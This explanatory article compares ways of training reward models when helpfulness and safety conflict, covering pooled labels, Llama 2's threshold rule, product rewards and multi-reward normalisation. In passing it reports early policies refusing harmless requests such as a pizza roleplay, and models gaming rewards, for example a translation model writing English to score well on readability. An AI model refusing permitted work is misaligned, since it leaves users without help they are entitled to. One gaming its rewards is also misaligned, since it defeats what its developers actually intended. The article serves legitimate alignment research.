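# Prompt-conditioned reward models versus separate reward models for conflicting objectives

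## Reward models and preferences that conflict

A reward model scores replies to requests. Developers train it on human or AI judgements of which replies are better, then use its scores as the signal in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that makes a language model's high-scoring replies more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Judgements of replies can conflict, as when one reply is more helpful than another but also more dangerous. A typical reward model gives each reply a single score, so developers have to decide how that score should reflect the conflict. They can train separate reward models and combine their scores by a rule, or train one reward model whose score for the same reply changes with the text in its prompt. Other designs fall between these two, and all of them build on the same standard methods.

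### From preference pairs to scores

The raw material is the preference pair: two replies to the same request, with a label that marks the preferred one. Turning such labels into scores takes a statistical assumption, and the usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every item a hidden strength p and sets the probability that a judge prefers A to B at p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, rewrites each strength as e^r, where r can be any number. The formula then becomes

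P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The number r is the reward model's score. If two replies have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A reply that leads by 1 has about a 73% chance, and one that leads by 2 has about an 88% chance. These predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change them. A score is therefore meaningful only in comparison with another score from the same reward model, which complicates adding the scores of two reward models.

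To build the scorer, developers usually take a language model and attach a small linear layer that turns its internal state at the end of the reply into one number. For each preference pair they compute the loss

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

and adjust the network to reduce it. If the two replies have equal scores, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 when the chosen reply leads by 2 and rises to 2.13 when it trails by 2. Suppose now that many annotators label the same pair and a fraction f of them choose A. The loss is then smallest when A leads by log(f / (1 − f)), which is 1.39 for an 80–20 split and zero for an even one. The score gap therefore records how many people chose A. It has no separate place for how much they cared.

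### From scores to a policy

The language model in training is the policy. It writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm shifts the policy towards replies that score well. Left alone, this process tends to find text that scores highly for bad reasons, because the reward model is reliable only on replies similar to those in its training data. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an early account of the method from the AI company Anthropic, wrote the total reward as

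total reward = r − λ · KL(policy, starting policy).

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution of replies has moved from where it began, and λ sets how heavily the objective penalizes that movement. Real training runs generally stop well short of the exact optimum of this objective, where each reply's probability would be its starting probability times e^(r/λ), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

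The penalty is often weak. Bai and colleagues set λ at 0.001, and since the divergence typically stayed below 100, the penalty lowered the reward by less than 0.1. They suspected that it might be unnecessary. Their runs did show over-optimisation, though. They split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and then trained policies against one reward model while scoring them with the other. The two sets of scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples, after which scores from the reward model used in training were consistently higher than those from the independent one.

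### One request, three replies

The following invented example applies to every design discussed below. A user asks which household cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed. The question is risky because both a worried parent and someone planning harm might ask it. The policy can write three replies: a full answer with products, quantities and conditions; a partial answer that lists the combinations to avoid and what to do after exposure, but omits the quantities and conditions; or a refusal. Each reply has a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1.

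| Reply | Helpfulness h | Safety s |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Partial answer | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Refusal | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The full answer ranks highest on helpfulness, followed by the partial answer and then the refusal. The order is reversed for safety, so the two criteria give opposite labels to all three preference pairs. A policy trained on either score alone strongly favors one of the two extreme replies. With λ = 0.1 and a starting policy that writes each reply a third of the time, the optimal policy gives the full answer about 95% of the time if the reward is h, and refuses about 88% of the time if the reward is s. It gives the partial answer, which does tolerably on both criteria, 5% of the time under h and 12% under s.

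### The conflict in real data

Bai and colleagues ran into conflicting preferences in 2022. They collected two datasets from crowdworkers. In one, people asked for help with ordinary tasks and chose the more helpful and honest of two replies. In the other, people tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply, which was then treated as the worse one in training. The researchers mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. When they later checked a sample, their own labels matched the workers' only about 63% of the time.

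They then trained reward models on mixtures ranging from all helpfulness data to all harmlessness data in steps of 10%, always with 42,000 comparisons in total. A reward model trained on only one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other. If it had simply learned nothing about the other kind, it would have scored about 50%. A score well below that means the reward model had learned a rule that tends to rank those pairs in the wrong order, as in the example above, where ranking by h gets every safety pair wrong.

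Reward models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data did better than that suggests, especially the larger ones. Raising the weight on the harmlessness loss from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in a reward model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. The researchers guessed that the larger models in effect first classify the request as reasonable or harmful and then score the reply accordingly.

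The early policies, however, gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive. For example, they recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure at all. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness. A bare refusal gets a very good harmlessness score and is easy to learn. The data also held little guidance on what a *good* reply to a harmful request looks like, because the workers had been picking the worse reply at each turn. Replies like the partial answer hardly appeared as examples to follow. Training on a larger share of helpfulness requests partly fixed the problem.

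*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 reward models on more than 3,000 requests from real users and found weak evidence that the tension persisted. Among the ten best models overall, the helpfulness and harmlessness rankings had a correlation of −0.57, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. With only ten models, a correlation that strong would occur by chance a little under one time in ten. Selecting the ten by their overall average also makes the correlation more negative, since a model that is weak on one side needs strength on the other to make the list. Across all 19, models that were more accurate on helpfulness also tended to be more accurate on harmlessness. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, scored 0.815 on helpfulness pairs and 0.814 on harmlessness pairs, so one model can judge both well, at least when its instructions name the criterion, as they did in this test.

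### What happens when the labels go into one pool

The simplest way to handle conflicting preferences is to ignore the conflict, pool many labels, and train one reward model on them in the hope that the disagreements average out. In a sense they do, but nobody chose the rule for averaging them.

Part of the trouble is that annotators judge by unwritten criteria. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, cite agreement rates of only about 65% between human annotators on such comparisons. Much of the disagreement may come from missing context rather than carelessness. The better answer to a medical question may depend on whether the asker is a doctor, and the better answer to a technical question may depend on how much the asker already knows. An annotator who lacks that information has to make an assumption, which affects the label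 but isn't recorded.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as anything that affects the label but is not an input to the reward model, including the annotator's identity, the annotator's mood and the criterion in use. If developers merge a helpfulness dataset and a harmlessness dataset, the dataset each comparison came from becomes hidden context. The paper's main theorem is that, when there is hidden context, Bradley-Terry training ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each reply by its average chance of beating the other available replies.

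At the minimum of the loss, the win probabilities that the reward model predicts for a reply must add up to the same total as the reply's win rates in the data. (Regularisation adds a small correction that does not change the order of the replies.) A higher score always means a higher predicted total, so the reply with the higher actual total must have the higher score.

The result assumes unlimited data, a reward model flexible enough to fit any set of scores, and pairs drawn uniformly at random. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) restates it for an arbitrary distribution of comparison replies, showing that the ranking depends on which replies each one was compared with. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) notes that RLHF without a drift penalty picks the reply with the highest Borda count. With the penalty, the outcome also depends on the starting policy.

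#### A minority with a lot at stake

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The following values are invented for illustration. For 80% of users, a reply that mentions the grant is worth 4 and one that uses the space for other advice is worth 5. For the remaining 20%, the reply that mentions the grant is worth 10 and the one that doesn't is worth 0.

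Mentioning the grant is worth 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.2 on average, and the other advice is worth 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4.0. But 80% of the labels favour the other advice. Its Borda count is (0.5 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.65, against 0.35 for mentioning the grant, and the reward model scores it 1.39 higher. The policy therefore learns to leave the grant out. A loss of 1 point for each well-off student outweighs a gain of 10 for each poor one, because every label counts the same however strong the preference is.

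This is not quite ordinary majority rule either. In another of their examples, 60% of people value reply A at 10 and the rest value it at 0, 90% value B at 3 and the rest value it at 1, and everyone values C at 2. A has the highest average value and beats both B and C by 60 to 40. Yet B ranks first, with a Borda count of 0.60 against A's 0.57, because it beats C by 90 to 10. If C is removed from the comparisons, A ranks first.

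Whether ignoring the strength of preferences is a fault depends on the case. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that giving extra weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could also be quite dangerous. Making this choice by accident seems harder to defend.

#### The running example in the pool

If 60% of the pooled labels for the three replies about cleaning products follow helpfulness, 40% follow safety, and annotators always choose the reply that scores higher on the objective they apply, the full answer wins both of its comparisons 60 to 40. Its Borda count is then 0.57, compared with 0.50 for the partial answer and 0.43 for the refusal. If the shares are swapped, the refusal comes first. At an even split all three tie, and the reward model gets no signal about which reply is better. The partial answer stays at 0.50 for every mixture, so it never comes first alone, although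 its h and s add up to 1.3, compared with 1.0 for each of the others.

The result changes if annotators instead choose at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, so that a small gap in h or s makes the choice nearly 50–50. With the same 60–40 mixture, the partial answer now beats the full answer 51% of the time and the refusal 55% of the time, so it ranks first. Noisy choices, unlike decisive ones, carry some information about strength of preference.

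*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) turned that observation into bounds. It describes pooled training as fitting a "mythical user" whose tastes best explain everyone's labels. To measure how much the average real user can lose, it divides the best achievable average utility by the average utility that the trained policy delivers, in the worst case. This ratio depends on β, which is larger the more sharply people's choices follow their utilities. Without a limit on drift, the worst-case ratio for RLHF is at least about β and at most of the order of β². With a limit, it can grow exponentially in β, and under some ways of sampling the pairs it is unbounded. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that does well in direct comparison with any rival policy, keeps the ratio to about β/2. The paper shows that no method can do better in general when each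 user labels only one pair. These worst-case bounds are little guide to results on a typical dataset, but they rule out a general guarantee that pooled training serves people well on average.

#### Can the reward model work out the criterion by itself?

A reward model trained on data labeled by two criteria can sometimes infer from the request which one applies. Siththaranjan and colleagues found this when they started with the original labels in Anthropic's data, where most of the harmful requests were in the half labeled for harmlessness. To hide the criterion, they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite one.

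They trained three reward models on the altered data and tested them on 187 pairs of replies to jailbreaks, prompts written to trick an assistant into harmful answers. The reward model trained on helpfulness labels scored the harmful reply higher in 52.4% of cases, the one trained on harmlessness labels in 3.7%, and the pooled one in 25.1%. On harmless requests, the pooled reward model picked the more helpful reply 68.2% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the helpfulness model and 49.5% for the harmlessness model. The 25.1% figure comes from data built to make the problem as clear as possible, so ordinary pooled data may well do less damage. That reassurance does not extend to questions like the one about cleaning products, because their wording does not settle which criterion should apply.

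They also tried a repair that needs no extra labels. Their reward model outputs a range of possible scores for each reply instead of one number, and a wide range is a sign that hidden criteria disagree. Ranking replies by the low end of the range cut the jailbreak figure to 13.4% in the better of two versions, but lowered helpfulness accuracy by two points. This method always settles the conflicts it detects in favour of caution and cannot identify which criterion a given request calls for.

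Mixed labels also cannot be separated afterwards. *Distributional Preference Learning* proves that two populations with opposite average preferences can produce identical comparison data. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey, similarly reports that pairwise labels alone cannot identify hidden types of annotator, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more replies. Developers should therefore record the criterion at the time of labelling, or have someone label the data again under a stated criterion.

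### Four designs on one scale

Once developers label each preference pair with its criterion, they have several preference regimes, or sets of criteria for ranking replies (for example, "prefer the safer reply"). The four designs compared here differ in how much of the reward model the regimes share.

| Design | What the objectives share | What settles the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reward models with a fixed rule | Nothing after training | Weights, thresholds or products that developers choose in advance |
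| Constrained reinforcement learning | Usually nothing: one reward model and one cost model for harm | A limit on harm, with a weight that moves during training |
| Multi-head reward model | A network, with a separate output for each objective | Weights on the outputs |
| Prompt-conditioned reward model | A network and its output | The condition, a text such as a principle or rubric |

Meta's Llama 2 uses separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, so the two objectives share neither a network nor an output. A pooled reward model uses one network and one output for all its objectives, as a prompt-conditioned model does, but has no condition to distinguish them.

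Judging helpfulness and judging safety both require understanding the request, so sharing one network avoids duplicating that work. Sharing can also cause leakage, in which one preference influences scores that should follow another. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) reports this kind of interference inside reward models trained on both types of data. In the running example, a prompt-conditioned reward model without leakage would score the full answer 0.9 under "prefer the more helpful reply" and 0.1 under "prefer the safer reply". If it gave 0.4 under the safety condition, helpfulness would have leaked into the safety score.

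## Separate reward models combined by weights, thresholds or products

Developers who train a separate reward model for each of two objectives must combine the two scores into one reward. They can use a weighted sum, a threshold that switches from one score to the other, or a product. Meta's Llama 2, a family of chat models from 2023, is a well-documented early example of the threshold method.

### Llama 2's two reward models

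In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety because they doubted that a single model could do well on both. Annotators compared two replies under guidelines for either helpfulness or safety, so each label was tied to one criterion. They also rated how much better the preferred reply was, on a four-step scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better" or unsure. For safety comparisons, they recorded whether the replies were safe. Meta collected 1.4 million comparisons in all.

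Both reward models started from checkpoints of the chat model, so that they would know what the chat model knew. Without that knowledge, a reward model might favour invented facts. The team then made two changes to the standard loss. The first subtracts a margin m from the score gap:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m).

The margin is larger when annotators stated a stronger preference, so these scores partly reflect the strength of preference. In one version, m runs from 0 for the closest pairs to 3 for the clearest. This version raised the helpfulness model's accuracy on the clearest pairs from 79.1% to 80.7%, and overall accuracy from 62.5% to 62.9%. The second change trained the safety model to classify replies directly as safe or unsafe. This raised the share of unsafe replies scored below 0.5 from 73.0% to 90.4%. A threshold requires scores that are meaningful on their own,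 which ordinary Bradley-Terry scores are not.

The two models' training data overlapped. The safety model was trained on all of Meta's safety data and Anthropic's harmlessness data, with helpfulness data making up the remaining 10% of the mix. That 10% was especially useful for pairs in which both replies were safe. The helpfulness model was trained on all of Meta's helpfulness data, plus samples of the safety data and of public datasets.

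The table gives both models' accuracy on held-out comparisons, in per cent. "Clear pairs" are those that annotators rated "significantly better".

| Reward model | Safety test, all pairs | Safety test, clear pairs | Helpfulness test, all pairs | Helpfulness test, clear pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 64.5 | 94.3 | 56.2 | 64.6 |
| Helpfulness | 62.8 | 89.9 | 63.2 | 80.7 |

Each model beat the other on its own test. The helpfulness model scored only 1.7 points below the safety model on the safety test, while the safety model trailed by 7 points on the helpfulness test, and by 16 on pairs with a clear preference. Bai and colleagues' single-criterion reward models fell below chance outside their own field, but neither of these models did, probably because each was trained on some of the other's data. The averages are low mostly because of close calls. The safety model preferred a safe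 reply to an unsafe one 94.3% of the time, but it agreed with annotators on only 56.9% of pairs in which both replies were safe.

So specialised training helps, at least for helpfulness, but it may not require two models. Touvron and colleagues suggested that the tension between the objectives may confuse a single reward model, but they reported no single model trained on all of the data, and none whose prompt named the criterion. Their results therefore do not compare separate models with a prompt-conditioned one, the design that InternLM2's developers later chose in response.

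### The threshold and the flag

During reinforcement learning, Llama 2's reward followed this rule, with both scores between 0 and 1:

reward = s if the request is flagged or s < 0.15; otherwise reward = h.

The team flagged requests it considered likely to draw unsafe replies. After applying the rule, the team converted the result back to an unbounded score, standardised it and subtracted the usual penalty for drift.

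On Meta's safety test, 89% of the replies that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, so the threshold seldom penalises a safe reply. But only 55% of the unsafe replies scored below it. The rest are rewarded for helpfulness alone unless their request was flagged.

The appendix to *Llama 2* includes two replies, picked to illustrate the tension between safety and helpfulness, that show how much the flag can change the reward. One explains how the organisers of a Ponzi scheme set it up, and scores 0.21 for safety and 0.98 for helpfulness. Since 0.21 is above the threshold, the rule would give this reply 0.98 without a flag and 0.21 with one. The other declines to help a user cheat customers by selling them cars that don't run. It scores 0.95 for safety and 0.20 for helpfulness, so a flag would raise its reward almost fivefold.

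Flagging a harmless request can also do damage. In another example from the appendix, a user asks the model to play a woman with strong opinions about pizza, who thinks pineapple on it is "an abomination", and then invites her for a slice after work. A policy trained without safety data accepted, scoring 0.58 for safety and 0.84 for helpfulness. A policy trained on all of the safety data declined and called the topic unprofessional. This absurd refusal scored only 0.04 for helpfulness but 0.70 for safety, so the safety score alone would favor it.

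Llama 2 still improved on both objectives under this rule. From the third round of RLHF onward, it beat ChatGPT more than half the time on both helpfulness and safety, although Meta used its own reward models as judges. With GPT-4 as the judge, the margin was smaller, but the final version still won more than 60% of the time.

### Three rules on the running example

The question about cleaning products shows how differently the formulas combine the same scores. The full answer has h = 0.9 and s = 0.1, the partial answer has h = 0.6 and s = 0.7, and the refusal has h = 0.1 and s = 0.9.

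| Rule | Full answer | Partial answer | Refusal | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h + 0.25s | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.33 | Full answer |
| h + s | 1.00 | 1.30 | 1.00 | Partial answer |
| h + 3s | 1.20 | 2.70 | 2.80 | Refusal |
| h · s | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.09 | Partial answer |
| Llama 2, request not flagged | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 | Partial answer |
| Llama 2, request flagged | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.90 | Refusal |

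In the weighted sum h + v·s, the full answer scores highest for any v below 0.5, the partial answer between 0.5 and 2.5, and the refusal above 2.5. A fixed weight sets how much helpfulness a reply can lose for each point of safety it gains without lowering its total score. At v = 1, that is one point, whether or not the request is risky. Some designs let the weight vary with the request. The Safe RLHF project trained policies at a range of fixed weights to see how much the choice matters.

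A weighted sum also never gives the top reward to a compromise that is worse than a straight-line mixture of the two extremes, but a product can. Suppose the partial answer had h = 0.5 and s = 0.45. It would need v above 1.14 to beat the full answer and below 0.89 to beat the refusal, so no weight would put it first. A product would give the partial answer 0.23 and each of the others 0.09.

The product has an implicit weight, the exponent v in h · s^v, which is 1 by default but can be changed. The partial answer scores highest for any v between about 0.2 and 7, a much wider range than under the sum, so an error in the weight matters less in this example.

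However, the product requires scores with a true zero. Adding 5 to every helpfulness score doesn't change the ranking under a weighted sum, because all three replies gain equally. But it changes the products from 0.09, 0.42 and 0.09 to 0.59, 3.92 and 4.59, so the refusal ranks first. Raw Bradley-Terry scores have no true zero, so they can't be multiplied directly.

Llama 2's rule picks the partial answer when the request is unflagged and the refusal when it is flagged, even though the two reward models give the same scores in both cases. If the safety model scored the full answer 0.2 instead of 0.1, that answer would clear the 0.15 threshold and get a reward of 0.9 on an unflagged request. With the original scores, the dangerous full answer and the harmless refusal both get 0.1 on an unflagged request. The rule treats these rewards as comparable, although the first is a safety score and the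 second is a helpfulness score.

### Safe-completions

OpenAI used a product reward to train GPT-5, its flagship model of 2025. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the method as a replacement for training models to judge a request and then either comply or refuse. The earlier approach was brittle, as when OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a technical question about electrically igniting a firework compound but refused when a rewording made the same question sound more sinister.

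Safe-completion training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from examples of three kinds of reply: a direct answer, a high-level answer that leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. The second stage is reinforcement learning, where the reward is h · s, the product of a helpfulness score and a safety score that each range from 0 to 1. The safety score s is 1 for a reply that complies fully with the content policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and something in between for a borderline case. The helpfulness score h is high if the reply does what the user asked or serves the user's underlying goals in another way, such as by giving a well-explained refusal with useful suggestions.

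This broad definition of helpfulness can change which response wins, even with the same formula. In the running example, the refusal has h = 0.1 because it offers nothing. A refusal that explained the danger and told the user whom to call after exposure might have h = 0.5. Its product would then be 0.45, slightly more than the partial answer's 0.42.

The tests used about 9,000 safety-related requests from real ChatGPT traffic, with four replies to each. In a controlled comparison, two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe on clearly benign or malicious ones. Among replies judged safe, it scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on malicious requests, on a four-point scale. It was slightly less safe on malicious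 requests about illicit activity, though the extra failures were probably less severe.

Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy compared the two versions on 2,000 requests. They rated 90% of the safe-completion version's replies safe, and 87% of the refusal-trained version's. They found the safe-completion reply more helpful in 53% of cases and less helpful in 30%. The safe-completion version also gave a third fewer replies that they rated clearly unsafe. Among the released models, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies to requests related to biological risk carried moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's, but those two models differ in many ways besides their safety training.

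The controlled comparison is good evidence that the full method works better than refusal training. It is weaker evidence that multiplying the two scores helps, because the example replies changed along with the reward, and the study didn't train a version on a weighted sum of the same scores.

### When one score varies more than the other

Even rewards summed with equal weights may not influence training equally. This is easiest to see in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm. GRPO samples a group of replies to one request, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reply's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the reply's advantage, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers that reply's probability.

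When developers add up several rewards and normalise the total, the reward that varies most within the group has the most influence on the advantage. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) proved in *MO-GRPO* that if the rewards are uncorrelated and the group is large, each reward's correlation with the advantage equals its standard deviation divided by that of the total. For example, if two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total's is √26, or about 5.1, so their correlations with the advantage are about 0.20 and 0.98.

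In the running example, h and s have nearly the same spread across the three replies (0.33 and 0.34), so the equal-weight sum behaves as intended. But if the safety scores ran from 0 to 10, the same formula would in effect use v = 10, and the refusal would win. Such mismatches are likely with learned reward models, because training doesn't fix their scale. For example, Llama 2's margin term pushed scores towards the extremes. In a sum, using a margin for only one objective would raise that objective's effective weight.

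Ichihara and colleagues saw the effect in English-to-Japanese translation, where they used one reward for accuracy and another for readability, and the readability reward varied more. A small Llama model trained with GRPO raised its average readability score from 0.67 to 0.90, while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one case the model wrote simple English instead of Japanese and still scored 0.99 for readability. GPT-4o-mini, acting as a judge, preferred the trained model's translations to the untrained model's only 35.6% of the time.

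Their remedy is to normalise each reward separately before adding them, which gives uncorrelated rewards equal influence whatever their units. The judge then preferred the trained model's translations 68.8% of the time. In the running example, this method gives the three replies totals of −0.26, 0.59 and −0.33, so the partial answer scores highest. Multiplying every safety score by ten would not change these totals.

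Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, use the same idea and add a second normalisation across the whole training batch. They also found a separate reason to normalise first. With two replies and two pass-or-fail rewards, GRPO assigns advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 if one reply fails both and the other passes one. It assigns the same advantages if the better reply passes both, so the second success does not increase the advantage. Normalising each reward first gives −1.41 and 1.41 when the better reply passes both.

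The gains in their experiments were moderate. On a tool-use test, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 32.8% accuracy, compared with 30.2% under GRPO, and produced the right format 80.7% of the time, compared with 76.3%. In mathematics, with one reward for correct answers and another for staying within 4,000 tokens, a model of similar size scored 29.4% on a hard competition benchmark, compared with 23.1% under GRPO. It had scored 29.8% before training, but with far longer replies.

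If a developer multiplies a reward by a weight and then normalises it, the division cancels the weight, as *RVPO* (2026) points out for pass-or-fail criteria with different priorities. Weights therefore have to come after normalisation, which is where Liu and colleagues put them.

Normalising within each group can also magnify trivial differences. If every reply to a harmless request has a safety score between 0.98 and 0.99, dividing by the group's standard deviation makes that difference count as much as a large gap in helpfulness. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) instead estimates each reward's mean and standard deviation once, on a reference set, and keeps them fixed. Its stated reason is that these statistics would otherwise vary widely early in training, but fixing them should also keep small differences small.

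Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, address a narrower form of the problem. In their example, one of three rewards supplies 91.1% of the variance that GRPO divides by. They replace that variance with a sum of correlations, which doesn't depend on the rewards' units. With a 7-billion-parameter coding model, the average pass rate on four benchmarks was 51.5%, against 48.9% for GDPO and 47.3% for GRPO. But the method keeps the same summed reward and divides it by the same number for every reply in a group, so it can change how much a request contributes to training but not which reply scores highest. The running example with safety scored from 0 to 10 would still end in refusal.

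### When one reward is easier to earn

One reward can be easier to earn than another even when both are on the same scale. In the mathematics experiments by Liu and colleagues, models learned to write short replies within about 100 steps, and correctness dropped at first. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong replies on the competition benchmark by at most 1.3 percentage points, and not always in the expected direction. Overlong replies clearly increased only when the weight was cut to 0.25.

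Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, explain why with a simple model. One kind of reply always earns the easy reward and earns the hard one with probability η. Another kind aims at the hard reward. It earns both rewards with probability η, and otherwise earns the hard one alone with probability ρ. Under an equal-weight sum, the easy strategy is ahead on average by

(1 − η)(1 − ρ).

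With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the easy strategy earns 1.10 and the hard one 1.01. The gap is small, but the easy strategy always earns more unless one of the probabilities reaches 1. The paper proves that GRPO's average updates then lead to the easy strategy from any starting point, as do those of any rule that treats the two rewards alike and rewards a single success. In a calculation with these values, normalising each reward separately did not help.

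They propose a gate, which counts the easy reward only if the reply has also earned the hard one. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with rewards for correctness and brevity. When the two rewards were simply added, the model found a correct answer within four attempts on 22.0% of problems. With the gate, it did so on 58.1%, and its replies were 44% shorter than after training on correctness alone. Lowering the weight on brevity only delayed the collapse, and a weight that was safe for one model size failed for another.

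Liu and colleagues tested a similar gate, combined with separate normalisation, on a 7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on the competition benchmark rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of overlong replies also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. With the gate in place, lowering the weight on length again had the intended effect of steadily loosening the limit.

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *TEMPO*, apply a gate to whole groups of replies. The task is to predict the outcome of past events using only information from before a cut-off date. If any reply in a group cites later information, every reply in that group gets a reward of e^(−0.5n), where n is the number of such claims in that reply. Accuracy affects the reward only when the whole group is clean. If each reply has a 10% chance of a violation, a group of eight is clean only 43% of the time, so most groups get no reward for accuracy. When one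 model was trained on salary predictions, the share of clean groups rose from 0% to 81%.

They tested two models on three tasks, and the share of claims that used later information fell in all six cases. It ranged from 2.1% to 12.7% when models were only told the cut-off, and from 0.6% to 3.7% after training. Accuracy rose in five cases and fell from 0.690 to 0.630 in the sixth, where the untrained model may have scored higher because of remembered outcomes. Some violations remained even with a hard gate, and a method that filters claims after the model has written them left fewer in five of the six cases.

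Zhang and Stadie first tried a weighted sum. Within 50 steps, the share of listed evidence that the model used in its reasoning fell from 88% to 53%, and by step 200 more than 90% of its outputs were malformed. Later versions added the gate but also changed several other things, so the gate doesn't account for all of the improvement.

For the question about cleaning products, a group gate would work in two steps. While the policy still writes some full answers, the reward only discourages those and scores the partial answer and the refusal equally. Once full answers are rare, helpfulness counts, and the partial answer scores 0.6 against the refusal's 0.1. This assumes that the partial answer passes the safety test. If the threshold is 0.75, the partial answer fails with its safety score of 0.7, and the policy learns to refuse.

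Most of these experiments pair a hard task with an easy side condition such as length. Helpfulness and safety fit this pattern less neatly, because safety is usually the easy reward, as Bai and colleagues' over-cautious early policies suggest, but also the objective developers tend to put first. If a gate gives the helpfulness reward only to safe responses, a refusal still earns the full safety reward. Suppose that reward is 1 and an attempt at a partial answer turns out unsafe, and so earns nothing, one time in five. The attempt then has a higher expected reward than refusing only if the helpfulness bonus is above 0.25. The gate protects safety, but the size of the remaining rewards still determines how often the policy refuses.

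### The cost of a second model

Each Llama 2 reward model is about as large as the language model it was built from. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. Reinforcement learning already needs memory for the policy and for a frozen copy of it, which is used to compute the drift penalty, so a second reward model of that size adds another 140 gigabytes to an already large total.

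The extra time is harder to estimate. Touvron and colleagues report about 330 seconds per reinforcement learning step with the 70-billion-parameter policy, but they don't break that figure down. They ran between 200 and 400 steps, which comes to 18 to 37 hours. Generating replies probably takes longer than scoring them, because the policy produces them one token at a time, while a reward model reads a finished reply in one pass. Some of these passes can be skipped under Llama 2's rule, since the helpfulness score isn't needed when a request is flagged or the safety score is very low.

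Upkeep may be the largest expense of using separate reward models. As the policy changes, its replies become less like those the reward models were trained on, and the reward models' accuracy can drop quickly. Meta therefore collected new comparisons every week, in 14 batches, and retrained its reward models as the data came in. With two reward models, developers have to maintain two sets of guidelines and labels as well as the models themselves, but they can retrain or replace one model without changing the other.

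A prompt-conditioned reward model avoids storing a second set of weights in memory, but it may still need a second pass, because it has to process the reply once under each condition. A shared network with two outputs produces both scores in a single pass.

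## One reward model with several heads

In a multi-head reward model, each head is a small layer on top of a shared network and scores one attribute of the reply. In NVIDIA's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, for example, a linear layer turns the network's internal state at the end of the reply into five numbers, which rate helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity from 0 to 4. Developers still have to combine these numbers, using weights that are either fixed or change between requests.

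### Ratings instead of pairs

The heads usually learn from ratings. A human or AI annotator grades a reply on each attribute, and training minimises

loss = sum over attributes of (predicted rating − actual rating)².

Converting ratings to preference pairs discards information. A pair of replies rated 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3.

Ratings also change what the reward model learns when annotators disagree. With enough data, each head's output approaches the average rating, so the ranking no longer follows the Borda count. In the college-admissions example, if students graded both replies honestly, the reply that mentions the Pell Grant would rank first, although only 20% of them prefer it. Averaging works only if annotators use the scale the same way, which pairwise labels don't require.

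### ArmoRM

ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model from June 2024, sets the weights on its objectives separately for each request. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built it in three steps, described in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*.

They froze the network of an existing Bradley-Terry reward model and fitted 19 linear outputs to about 585,000 rated examples from eight datasets, with the ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Because the network was frozen, this was ordinary linear regression, which they ran on a CPU. Most examples had ratings for only a few attributes, so the loss ignored missing ratings.

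Five of the outputs predict the same attributes as NVIDIA's model. Another five predict an overall score, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Five more concern code, three predict overall quality ratings from other datasets, and one predicts whether a reply is safe. Helpfulness appears twice because human annotators rated it in one dataset and GPT-4 rated it in another, under different guidelines.

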